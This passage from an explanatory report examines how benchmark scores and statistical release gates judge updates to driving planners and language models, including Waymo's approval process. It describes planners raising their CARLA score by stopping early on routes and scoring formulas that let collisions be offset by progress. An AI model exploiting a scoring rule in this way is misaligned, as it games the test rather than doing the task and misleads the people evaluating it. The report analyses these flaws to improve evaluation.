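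Driving against traffic or running a red light can now reduce a scene's score to zero. But the additional weighted terms reduced the penalty for failing the time-to-collision check from 5/12 of the marks for a scene (42 percent) to 5/16 (31 percent). A planner can make up for a failed lane-keeping check with a rise of 0.4 in its progress score.

Under the revised score, a planner gets full marks on a metric if the human driver in the recording failed it too, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains. This is sensible when everyone has to leave the lane to pass a parked van. But the rule considers only whether the human failed the metric, so a planner that strays much further than the human did also gets full marks. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the lane-keeping check is also switched off at intersections, where the map's lane markings may be unreliable.

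Zhu and colleagues ran the two-stage test on 450 original scenes and 5,462 follow-ups. ReCogDrive-2B had gained 0.105 on the original scenes under the old score, but in the two-stage test its overall score went from 0.278 to 0.270, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first stage, reinforcement learning raised its drivable-area score from 0.827 to 0.907 but cut its extended-comfort score from 0.764 to 0.329. The gain vanished partly because of the new formula and partly because the two-stage test gave the planner computer-generated images in place of recorded ones. NoRD still gained 0.079 in the two-stage test.

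### How CARLA prices a collision

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for planners, which drive long routes among simulated traffic. The score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under the older rules, set out in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the factor by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light run by 0.7.

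Repeated multiplication made it profitable to stop early. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best stopping point. If a planner's penalty factor shrinks to a fraction I of its value with each kilometre, then its expected score after completing a share x of a route of length L is

score(x) = 100 × x × I^(xL)

which is highest at x = −1 / (L × ln I), or at the end of the route if this exceeds 1. For their planner, with I at 0.43 and L at about 10.3 kilometres, the best share was 11.5 percent. When they made the planner stop early, its average completion fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The driving had not improved at all.

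The CARLA Leaderboard changed the penalty in March 2025 because entrants were using this strategy. The current formula, in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of the costs of all infractions)

The penalty is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for missing a stop sign. If the car commits infractions at a constant rate, its score now always rises as it drives farther.

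This removes the reward for stopping, but it also rewards continuing when stopping would be safer. Suppose a planner hits one pedestrian per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it stops after the first kilometre, it scores 10 × 1/2 = 5. If it completes the route and hits nine more people, it scores 100 × 1/11, or about 9.1. Under the old rule, the full route would have scored about 0.1. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that a collision can also block the route or cause a timeout, so in practice it often lowers the score by more than its listed penalty. This makes it harder for a planner to raise its score by continuing through collisions, but the formula still makes it possible.

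Hitting one pedestrian halves the score under both versions, so a planner that hits someone and finishes the route outscores one that drives perfectly but stops after 49 percent of it. Under the current version, running four fewer stop signs also makes up for hitting one pedestrian. The table compares the current CARLA score with the revised NAVSIM score, assuming no other infractions and no exception for human behaviour.

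| Loss | Revised NAVSIM | Current CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian at fault | Scene scores 0; gains in other scenes can offset it | Route score halves; completing more of the route can offset it |
| Running a red light | Scene scores 0; gains in other scenes can offset it | Route score falls by 29 percent; completing more of the route can offset it |
| Leaving the road | Scene scores 0; gains in other scenes can offset it | The off-road stretch earns nothing |
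| Too little time to avoid a crash | Costs 5/16 of the scene's marks; progress can offset it | No penalty unless a crash follows |
| Harsh movement | Costs 2/16 for each failed comfort check; progress can offset it | No direct penalty |

### The limits of a gate

A non-compensation gate would block these trades only for the metrics the developer names. If it covered only the terms in the original NAVSIM score, it would not detect ReCogDrive-2B's fall in direction compliance. A gate with zero tolerance for declines in direction compliance would block that candidate.

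Even then, the gate can be no more precise than the measurement. NAVSIM's direction check measures how far the car drives against traffic within any one second. It gives full marks below 2 metres and half marks from 2 to 6 metres. A car moving at walking pace could therefore drive against traffic for a whole scene and pass. In Zhu and colleagues' wrong-way test, only 31 of the 42 wrong-way paths scored zero on the check. The revised version also ignores wrong-way driving inside intersections.

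Developers could gate more metrics and measure them more finely, but some losses are worth accepting. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a planner's path before the car follows it and looks for an alternative if the path seems unsafe. The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on one CARLA-based benchmark. On another benchmark, planners with this system had higher driving scores than two competing planners but lower comfort, because the system prioritizes safe progress over a smooth ride. A zero-tolerance gate on comfort could block that kind of improvement. For metrics like comfort, Zhu and colleagues' advice to report continuous measurements alongside pass-or-fail scores seems more useful, since reviewers could notice a deterioration and judge whether it matters.

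## Statistical tests that block an update which may be worse on any slice

A non-compensation gate compares the fall in a critical metric with a tolerance, but a developer can only estimate that fall from a sample of test cases. With a few hundred cases, sampling error can make a harmless candidate appear to lose 3 points or a harmful one appear to improve. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a rule that limits the probability of releasing a candidate whose true score falls by more than the tolerance on any slice. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the developer keeps the current model.

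### Three ways to treat an uncertain fall

Suppose a developer measures the change on one slice, D̂, as the candidate's average score minus the incumbent's. The estimate has a standard error σ, and the tolerance is ε. Zhang and colleagues compare three release rules:

| Rule | Release if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε |

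For a 5 percent error rate, z is about 1.645. The point-estimate rule does not account for uncertainty. The no-detected-harm rule blocks a candidate only if there is statistically significant evidence that it fell by more than the tolerance. Developers apply a version of this rule when they release a model because they found no statistically significant regression. The non-inferiority rule requires evidence that the candidate did not fall by more than the tolerance, so its measured change must stay within the tolerance even after the developer subtracts the margin of error.

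In Zhang and colleagues' example, the candidate's true change is −0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this harmful candidate with probability 0.558, and the non-inferiority rule does so with probability 0.00083. The table adds results from the same formulas for the point-estimate rule and for more and less precise data.

| Probability of releasing the harmful candidate | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.20 |
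|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.227 |
| No detected harm | 0.088 | 0.558 | 0.815 |
| Non-inferiority | below 0.00001 | 0.00083 | 0.008 |

A developer who collects less data has a better chance of getting a harmful candidate released under the no-detected-harm rule. Under the non-inferiority rule, the chance of releasing a candidate whose harm exceeds the tolerance never exceeds 5 percent, and a developer who wants a release has a reason to test more.

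The no-detected-harm rule limits how often the developer blocks a candidate that is within the tolerance, rather than how often it releases one that is outside it. Wrongly blocking a candidate may be the more important error for a metric like passenger comfort, but that priority seems backwards for a metric that tracks serious harm.

The rules also give different results for Wu's driving planner. Its time-to-collision score fell by 0.0078, with a standard error of at most about 0.0026. At a tolerance of 0.005, the point-estimate rule would block the planner because the measured fall exceeds the tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule would release it because the data are consistent with a true fall of only 0.0036, which is within the tolerance. The planner would pass the non-inferiority test only if the tolerance were raised to about 0.012.

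### Many slices and many candidates

Zhang and colleagues show that the Bonferroni correction is unnecessary when a candidate has to pass on 32 slices. The correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. It is usually applied because anyone who runs many tests at a 5 percent error rate should expect some false positives.

Suppose the candidate is worse in French by more than the tolerance. The developer can't release it unless it passes the French test, and a valid test passes such a candidate at most 5 percent of the time. The tests on the other 31 slices can only block it, so the probability of release is also at most 5 percent. This holds for any number of slices, even if their results are correlated. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection-union test, and the same reasoning applies to clinical trials in which a drug must succeed on several outcomes.

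Zhang and colleagues checked this in simulations with 512 examples per slice and a tolerance of 0.02. The harmful candidate had a true drop of 0.022 on one slice and improved by 0.08 on every other slice. The safe candidate improved by 0.01 on every slice. They ran each setting 20,000 times.

| Percentage of trials ending in release | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate, point estimate | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
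| Harmful candidate, no detected harm | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Harmful candidate, non-inferiority | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Safe candidate, non-inferiority | 96.0 | 69.4 | 23.9 |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because it uses the Bonferroni correction. With 32 slices, the rule requires much stronger evidence of harm on any one slice to block the release.

The harmful slice was only 0.002 beyond the tolerance, which almost nobody would notice, so the figure of 99.7 percent is less alarming than it looks. Larger falls are easier to detect, but by a normal approximation, an update with a fall of 0.05, two and a half times the tolerance, would still pass the no-detected-harm rule in about a third of trials with 32 slices.

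The last row of the table shows that the non-inferiority test can often block a safe update. The safe candidate had improved on every slice, yet it passed all 32 tests in only about a quarter of trials, because each slice gave it another opportunity to fail by chance. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed all of them in every trial. Correlation between slices also helps. When the 32 simulated slices shared all their random variation, the safe candidate passed 96 percent of the time with 512 examples. Slices made from translations of the same questions might get part of this benefit.

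Searching over many candidates raises the risk of releasing one that should be blocked, because only one has to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. Each passed its test less than 5 percent of the time, but at least one of the 100 passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the error rate allowed for each test by 100 reduced that figure to 3.0 percent.

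A developer can avoid that correction in two ways. It can use separate development data to choose one candidate, and then test only that one. Or it can fix an order in advance, test the candidates in that order at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first failure. With a fixed order, a harmful candidate can get through only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

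The simulated candidates were independent of one another. Successive checkpoints of one model behave similarly, so searching through them would probably raise the risk less. A developer who repairs a rejected candidate and tests it again on the same data is also searching, and Zhang and colleagues require new data for the second test.

Repeatedly checking the results as data come in causes a similar problem. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tests whether an update changes a model's decisions outside an area that the developer declared before training. In its simulations, the true rate of such changes was exactly the 2 percent limit. An ordinary 5 percent test, recalculated after every five examples, wrongly certified 33 percent of these updates. A sequential test, which stays valid however often the developer checks the results, wrongly certified 3.3 percent.

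### How many examples a certificate needs

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples per slice that is enough for a good candidate to pass:

n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

Here α is the error rate, K is the number of slices and β is the accepted probability of blocking the good candidate. The margin γ is the true change plus the tolerance. W is the width of the range of possible score differences between the two models on one example. If scores run from 0 to 1, the difference runs from −1 to 1, so W is 2.

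Take a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, with a tolerance of 0.03, 10 slices, a 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of passing. The formula gives

(4 / 0.0018) × (1.731 + 1.978)² ≈ 30,600 examples per slice

or about 306,000 in total. NAVSIM's whole standard test set has 12,146 scenes. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Examples per slice |
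|---|---|
| None | 30,600 |
| 1 slice | 20,000 |
| 100 slices | 39,600 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | 275,000 |
| True gain of 0.03 on every slice | 7,600 |
| True loss of 0.02 on every slice | 275,000 |

The number of slices has little effect on the sample size needed for each slice. The margin matters far more, since halving it quadruples the sample size. A candidate whose loss is close to the tolerance leaves little margin, so certifying it takes a very large sample, even though the rule allows the loss.

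These figures are high partly because the formula uses only the range of the scores, so it allows for the two models giving opposite results on every example. In practice, most updates leave most answers unchanged. If the two models differ in correctness on only 5 percent of examples, a normal approximation suggests that about 760 examples per slice would be enough. Zhang and colleagues caution that such approximations do not automatically carry the same guarantee, but they recommend valid tests that account for the actual variance.

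Their experiment with real models used the cautious bound and far too little data. They trained small neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, treated each of the ten digits as a slice, and set the tolerance to 0.03. The final test had only 35 to 37 images per digit. With 36 images, a candidate had to beat the incumbent's measured accuracy on every digit by about 0.38 to pass. The incumbent was about 95 percent accurate, so even a perfect candidate would have failed.

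The experiment had two versions, with five runs each. In one, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent. The gate rejected all five blends of the old and new networks, although on separate images none did worse than the incumbent by more than one image on any digit. In the other version, further training on only the digits 0 to 4 cut accuracy to 73 percent. Blending the old and new networks recovered most of this loss, but the gate rejected those blends too. In all ten runs, the developer would have kept the incumbent and learned nothing about the candidates, because the sample size had already determined the result.

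Keeping the incumbent model is cautious only if that model is acceptable. It passes the test automatically because its difference from itself is zero, which is not evidence that it is safe. If a candidate would have prevented serious errors that the incumbent makes, blocking it for lack of data leaves people exposed to those errors.

Testing can cost much less if the main expense is labels, which are people's judgements about which answers are correct. Balachandran (2026) notes in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that two models giving the same answer are equally right or wrong, so only the examples on which they disagree can affect the difference in accuracy. A developer can find these examples without any labels. If the models disagree on 2 percent of examples, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 2 percentage points.

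In replayed tests, 56 percent of benign updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling examples at random. The method detected 98.6 percent of real regressions and raised no false alarms. Most of the tests involved small classifiers, although 70 of the 785 model pairs were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned for classification.

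This saving depends on outputs that clearly either match or differ. Two chatbots rarely produce identical text, and Balachandran excludes open-ended answers that a judge has to score. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's chat responses. On open-ended chat, they could not certify any of the updates they tested. Metrics such as compliance with dangerous requests often depend on open-ended text, so a developer would still need to have many responses judged.

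### Tolerated losses over successive releases

Because the tolerance applies to each release separately, small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 0.03, a model that starts with a 95 percent success rate on some task could fall to about 65 percent after ten releases, even if each release passed its test correctly. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from clinical trials in which each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last.

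The risk of a false pass also grows with the number of tests. With ten independent tests at a 5 percent error rate, the probability of at least one false pass could reach 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a total error budget among the releases in advance. Usama and Qadir use a schedule that can continue indefinitely, giving release number t an error rate of 6α/(π²t²), where α is the total budget. If α is 5 percent, the first release gets about 3 percent and the tenth about 0.03 percent. In the earlier example, the tenth release would need about 51,700 examples per slice instead of 30,600.

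An error budget limits false passes, but not losses that the tests correctly allow. Zhang and colleagues name three remedies for these losses but did not try them. The developer can compare every release with one fixed reference model, keep a cumulative budget of tolerated losses, or set a target for the whole sequence of releases.

If a developer divides a cumulative budget of 0.03 evenly over ten releases, each release gets a tolerance of 0.003, which takes 100 times as many examples to test as 0.03 would, or about 3 million per slice. Comparing each release with a fixed reference avoids this, because every test can use the full 0.03. But a fixed reference becomes outdated. If it scored 90 percent and the incumbent now scores 95 percent, a candidate could drop to just above 87 percent and still pass. A developer could require candidates to pass against both the reference and the incumbent,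 which would limit sudden falls as well as slow ones.

The worst case requires every release to lose nearly the maximum, and real losses may be smaller or cancel out. Usama and Qadir prove a similar result for changes in a model's decisions outside the declared areas. The total change from the original model is at most the sum of the changes at each step, and it equals that sum only if no decision changes more than once. If each update can change up to 5 percent of decisions, this bound stops being informative after about 20 updates.

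### Requiring an improvement as well as no serious loss

A candidate could pass a non-inferiority test on every slice and still have a lower average score than the incumbent, because the tolerances allow small losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate test of the aggregate score if the developer wants to rule this out.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* gives a rule for product changes that combines the two requirements, using success metrics to check for improvement and guardrail metrics to check for losses. Spotify uses the rule when it tests changes to its app on randomly chosen users. In one example, the team hopes to increase the time people spend listening to music. Podcast listening is the guardrail, because the extra music listening might replace time spent on podcasts.

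Only the success metrics need a correction for multiple tests. An update has to improve just one of them, so each additional metric gives a useless change another chance to look successful. With three independent metrics, each with a 5 percent error rate, the probability of at least one false success is about 14 percent. Dividing each metric's error rate by three brings that probability back to about 5 percent. The guardrails don't need this correction because, like the slices, they all have to pass.

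Guardrails reduce statistical power, the probability that a good change ships. Suppose a change improves one success metric and leaves five guardrail metrics unchanged. If all six tests have 80 percent power and are independent, the change passes all of them only 26 percent of the time. To guarantee 80 percent power overall without assuming independence, the team would have to limit the chance that each test wrongly rejects the change to 3.3 percent. That takes roughly twice as much data per metric as running each test at 80 percent power.

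Requiring both an improvement and no serious loss makes every kind of release rarer. A useless change has to pass a success metric by chance and then pass the guardrails too. A harmful change has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the guardrail it damages, however much it improves the success metrics. A beneficial change can fail either requirement, so a team that plans its sample size around the success metric alone will reject many good changes and may wrongly blame the guardrails for being too strict.

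Spotify also checks all of these metrics for any significant deterioration. This check resembles the no-detected-harm rule, but Spotify uses it in addition to the non-inferiority tests. With enough data, it would catch a guardrail metric that had clearly got worse but could still pass its non-inferiority test because the decline was within the tolerance. It also covers metrics that have no guardrail test, such as the share of users whose app crashes.

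For critical metrics, live tests like these expose users to the candidate before anyone knows whether it is harmful, so a developer would want offline tests to rule out serious harm first.

### Gates for language models in 2026

Companies that build products on someone else's language model may not control when it changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that these companies write their own requirements for each category of risk, and review any update that misses one before adopting it. An example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95 percent on database code, correct formatting every time, and no security violations.

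Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on several Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for authentication and database queries remained stable across versions, while tasks that required structured data broke more often, a difference that an overall score could have hidden. But they acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by intuition and that the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Requiring zero violations also provides little assurance with so few tests. Even if all 25 prompts had tested security and none had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 11 percent.

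*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate estimates the probability that the candidate system's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the current system's. In the stricter of two settings, it releases the candidate only if this probability is under 40 percent, and otherwise blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, block the release even if they occur in only one test case, and missing evidence never counts as a pass.

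Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates whose pass rate had fallen by 5 points, stayed the same or risen by 5 points. The table gives their results for 200 test cases. The last row is an approximate calculation of how a non-inferiority test with a 5 percent error rate would do on the same data.

| Percentage released | Fallen by 5 points | Unchanged | Risen by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 29.3 | 82.1 | 99.8 |
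| AGO gate, stricter setting | 22.2 | 76.2 | 99.4 |
| Non-inferiority test (approximate) | 1.4 | 22 | 83 |

The gate does only slightly better than the point estimate. With 20 to 100 cases, it released between 30 and 35 percent of the worse candidates. With the more lenient limit of 50 percent, it sometimes released more of them than the point estimate did. The non-inferiority test would block most of the unchanged candidates, but this does little harm if they offer no benefit. Its main drawback is that it would also block 17 percent of the better candidates. That looks worthwhile for a critical metric, although few updates improve a pass rate by 5 points and smaller improvements would pass less often.

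These calculations assume that the scores are right, but in many language-model tests another model judges the answers. Zeloni and colleagues measured how well two older OpenAI models could distinguish answers supported by the documents from unsupported ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.78, though GPT-4o scored only 0.62 on legal contracts. GPT-4.1 nano's errors were easy to overlook because its output was always correctly formatted and included plausible explanations.

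An unreliable judge makes regressions look smaller. If a judge correctly classifies 80 percent of good answers and 80 percent of bad answers, a true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3 points on average. More test cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a comparison with human labels for each new client before the judge's scores can affect a decision.

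Averages within a slice can also hide changes. Usama and Qadir trained one model on medical questions and found that its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points. But of every 1,000 answers on those subjects, about 44 had become right and 33 had become wrong, a total of 7.7 percent. A non-inferiority test on average accuracy would correctly pass this update, but a user who relied on some of those 33 answers would be worse off.

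### A developer that switched its gate off

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese logistics company SF Express, report in *Trace2Policy* that a gate did more harm than good. Their system reviews disputes over liability for damaged parcels. A language model follows written rules to approve or reject each claim and assign it to a category. Other language-model calls revise the rules after each batch of errors. The gate tested each revision on 15 earlier cases and undid it if approve-or-reject accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points.

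They compared rules developed with and without this gate on 139 other cases. They did three training runs for each and had two Claude models apply the rules.

| Accuracy (percent) | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject, Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Approve or reject, Opus 4.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 |
| Category, Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 50.1 |
| Category, Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 50.4 |

The gate had no detectable effect on the decisions it was supposed to protect, and it lowered category accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Zha and colleagues report that they turned it off for deployment, though the caption of another table describes a gate during training as always on.

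The gate's design explains much of this result. One case out of 15 is 6.7 percentage points, so a net loss of a single case was enough to undo a revision. If a harmless revision changes three decisions, each equally likely to become right or wrong, it has a 50 percent chance of a net loss. The gate would therefore have discarded many useful revisions because of noise. It also ignored category accuracy, so it could discard revisions that improved that metric.

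Almost no update could have passed a proper non-inferiority test on 15 cases, so using one would not have helped. The developer needed more test cases, or a tolerance wide enough for the sample it had. Category accuracy is also not obviously a critical metric. If the gate had prevented rare but serious wrong decisions, giving up 5 points of category accuracy might have been justified, but the experiment did not measure that kind of harm.

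The same paper also describes a practitioner who replaced the 62 existing rules with a decision tree of four rules, without testing the change first. On 40 held-out cases, accuracy averaged across five models was 67.5 percent with the new rules and 75.1 percent with the old ones. Zha and colleagues conclude that every change to the rules needs a regression gate, which is hard to reconcile with their decision to turn off their own. Testing each finished set of rules on more cases would be more likely to catch a drop that large, and would avoid having to judge every small revision on 15 cases.

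## How Waymo approves a new release of its driving software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has an internal Safety Board decide whether to release new driving software, rather than using a statistical gate, which turns test results into a decision by formula. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that inform the board's decision. They all write for Waymo, so the paper is the company's account of its own procedure.

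The board has to decide whether a release is free of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses an industry standard's definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". A candidate could therefore pass despite being slightly worse than the current release, if its remaining risk is acceptable, or fail despite being better.

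According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out this review before it releases "safety-relevant" software updates, expands into new areas or introduces a new type of vehicle. The post does not define "safety-relevant", so it is unclear how many routine updates skip the full review.

### The twelve criteria

The first three criteria in the table cover the system's design, the next six cover its driving, and the last three cover how Waymo handles known problems. The last column shows whether each criterion depends mainly on overall rates and scores or on particular hazards, behaviours and events.

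| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Particular hazards |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do | Particular vulnerabilities |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement | Particular requirements |
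| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users cause | Both |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Aggregate |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stopping, slowing and stranding | Aggregate |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios, compliance rates and a sample of events | Both |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Both |
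| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury | Mainly particular situations |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause | Particular bugs |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low" | Particular risks |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in operation | Particular events |

Predicted collision risk is the closest of these to an aggregate benchmark score. Waymo predicts collision rates from real collisions, near misses and simulations of how events could have turned out, then compares those rates with a benchmark derived from human driving. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference, how the car handles specific types of interaction, and whether the predicted rates have got worse since earlier releases. A regression counts as evidence, but Favarò and colleagues do not say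 that it blocks a release.

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo sorts scenarios into groups and compares the car with a reference, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Within a group, doing better than the reference in one scenario can offset doing worse in another. But each group has its own minimum passing score, so good results in conflicts with other cars cannot offset poor results in conflicts with pedestrians.

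None of the twelve criteria rewards comfort or shorter journeys. The NAVSIM score rewards progress, whereas Waymo treats a failure to make progress as a problem in itself, for example when a car stops near a fast road or delays other vehicles. Trade-offs among the criteria are therefore mostly between kinds of safety evidence. The wish to launch a more capable service may still influence the decision-makers.

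### Whether a strong result can offset a weak one

Favarò and colleagues' description of Waymo's process implies that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, though they do not say so outright. Waymo sets a target for each criterion before an evaluation and then combines the results in what they call a "qualitative aggregation of residual risk". Some criteria may carry more weight than others, but none dominates, and Waymo has no formal order of gates. They add that a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk.

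The board can evidently still stop a release over a single event, although no published rule requires it to. Favarò and colleagues report in a footnote that individual events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but they do not describe the events.

There are good reasons not to require a release to pass every criterion. If an acceptable release had a 5 percent chance of failing each of twelve independent criteria, that requirement would block it 46 percent of the time. Some criteria measure whether staff have finished a process, so a release may miss one because someone closed an issue late rather than because the car is dangerous.

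The drawback is that discretion is least reliable when a release improves most results but worsens one, which is also when a gate would be most useful. After months of work, the release's supporters have a strong incentive to find an innocent explanation for the worse result. Setting targets in advance helps because people inside the company can at least see that the release missed one, though outsiders still can't.

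### Who decides, and what happens after a missed target

Each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A Steering Committee of senior technical and management staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision. The committee weighs conflicting evidence first, and the board may disagree with the committee. Favarò and colleagues give no rule for settling such disagreements.

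Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, write that Waymo delays a change if it has not established readiness, and addresses the critical issues first. According to the 2025 paper, the board can also exclude certain driving conditions, such as dense fog, release the software gradually, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, or assign more of those miles to cities where Waymo is more confident in the system.

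A mileage cap limits total harm but does not make each mile safer. Suppose a release has 20 percent more collisions per mile than the current one, and Waymo lets it drive only half as many miles. It would cause 40 percent fewer collisions in total, but each mile it drove near a pedestrian would still be riskier for that pedestrian. Keeping the cars out of fog, by contrast, removes the situation in which they perform badly.

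Waymo can apparently also release software with known problems. If the system has not passed the test for a requirement, staff assess the resulting risk and track it if it is above "very low". They must review and approve each tracked issue and resolve it by a deadline, but Favarò and colleagues do not say that all of these issues must be closed before release.

After release, Waymo monitors the fleet to check its predictions, and it can suspend all or part of the service.

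### What Waymo does not disclose

Favarò and colleagues omit their targets and quantitative benchmarks. One criterion has the placeholder "X%" in place of a frequency threshold. They also give no weights, no required level of statistical confidence, no results for any release, and no count of how many releases the board has delayed or rejected. Even with all of Waymo's test results for a candidate release, a reader could not tell from the paper whether the release should pass.

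The paper gives no thresholds because, it says, industry and regulators need to agree on metrics before they can agree on minimum benchmarks. It refers readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. This is a fair reason not to propose thresholds for the whole industry yet, but it does not explain why Waymo cannot list the thresholds it already uses.

### How much driving a safety claim needs

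NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second scenes add up to 13.5 hours of driving. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that would be about 340 miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars cause no deaths during the test, the required number of miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

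where C is the confidence level and F is the highest acceptable number of deaths per mile. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. With F at that rate and C at 95 percent, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and their total driving time would be about 800,000 times that of NAVSIM's test set.

The next table gives other distances calculated with Kalra and Paddock's formulas, all at 95 percent confidence. The last column assumes the same fleet of 100 cars.

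| What the developer wants to show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, with none in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with none in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, with one death in the test | 435 million | 20 years |
| A death rate near 1.09, estimated to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

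Injuries are common enough to measure, but deaths are too rare, and measuring them gets harder as cars become safer. If the current release's death rate is half that of human drivers, showing that a new release is no worse takes about 550 million miles without a death. If the developer then changes the software, it can no longer assume that the results from those miles apply to the new version.

Short tests are still useful despite these figures. Hours of difficult traffic reveal more than hours on an empty road, and developers don't need millions of miles to discover that a planner fails a safety check in 4 percent of scenes. But a NAVSIM result can support a claim about deaths only if the developer has evidence linking the benchmark's checks to deaths on real roads.

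Waymo assesses a new release using simulation, near misses, tests of dangerous situations, and data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) question how well companies can use less severe crashes to predict deaths. They also see a problem with combining miles from different software versions, because a defective update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company could withdraw it. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, but that record covers many releases and cannot rule out a rare new fault in the next one.

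### Claims, certificates, safety cases and approvals

A passed benchmark test, a statistical certificate, a safety case and a regulator's approval would each establish something different about the same software.

| | What it is about | Evidence | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark claim | A difference in scores on a particular test | Results for both versions | Whoever made the claim, usually by correcting it |
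| Statistical certificate | The probability of wrongly passing a harmful candidate | A sample, a valid test and its assumptions | The developer, for its choice of data, metrics and test |
| Safety case | A system in a stated use and environment | Tests, hazard analyses, operating data and arguments that connect them | The developer |
| Regulator's approval | Permission to sell or operate a system under particular rules | Whatever the rules require, such as documents, audits and tests | The authority for its assessment, and the manufacturer for its product |

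A claim that a planner scores higher on NAVSIM can be true even if the car is dangerous, for example because the planner cannot drive in snow. The person making the claim needs to report the score honestly and follow any rule about regressions, such as Wu's gate, but does not have to show that the test resembles the roads where people will use the car.

A statistical certificate covers only what the developer tested, and a harmful candidate can still pass those tests by chance. Statistics cannot determine whether that error rate is low enough given the possible harm, so the developer has to decide.

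A developer has to defend these choices in its safety case. It might use a certificate as evidence that collisions have not increased in tested scenarios, but it would then need to argue that the scenarios cover the planned roads, that the simulator is accurate and that staff can respond to faults the tests missed. Waymo uses its safety case to examine whether the approval procedure is sound, while its Safety Board is accountable for each release decision. A sound procedure can still produce a bad decision, so each decision needs checking too.

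Requiring a regulator's approval gives someone outside the company the legal power to refuse a release, but it doesn't necessarily add new information. If the regulator relies on the company's simulations and they are wrong, both may make the same mistake.

### Approval in the United States, the UN system and the EU

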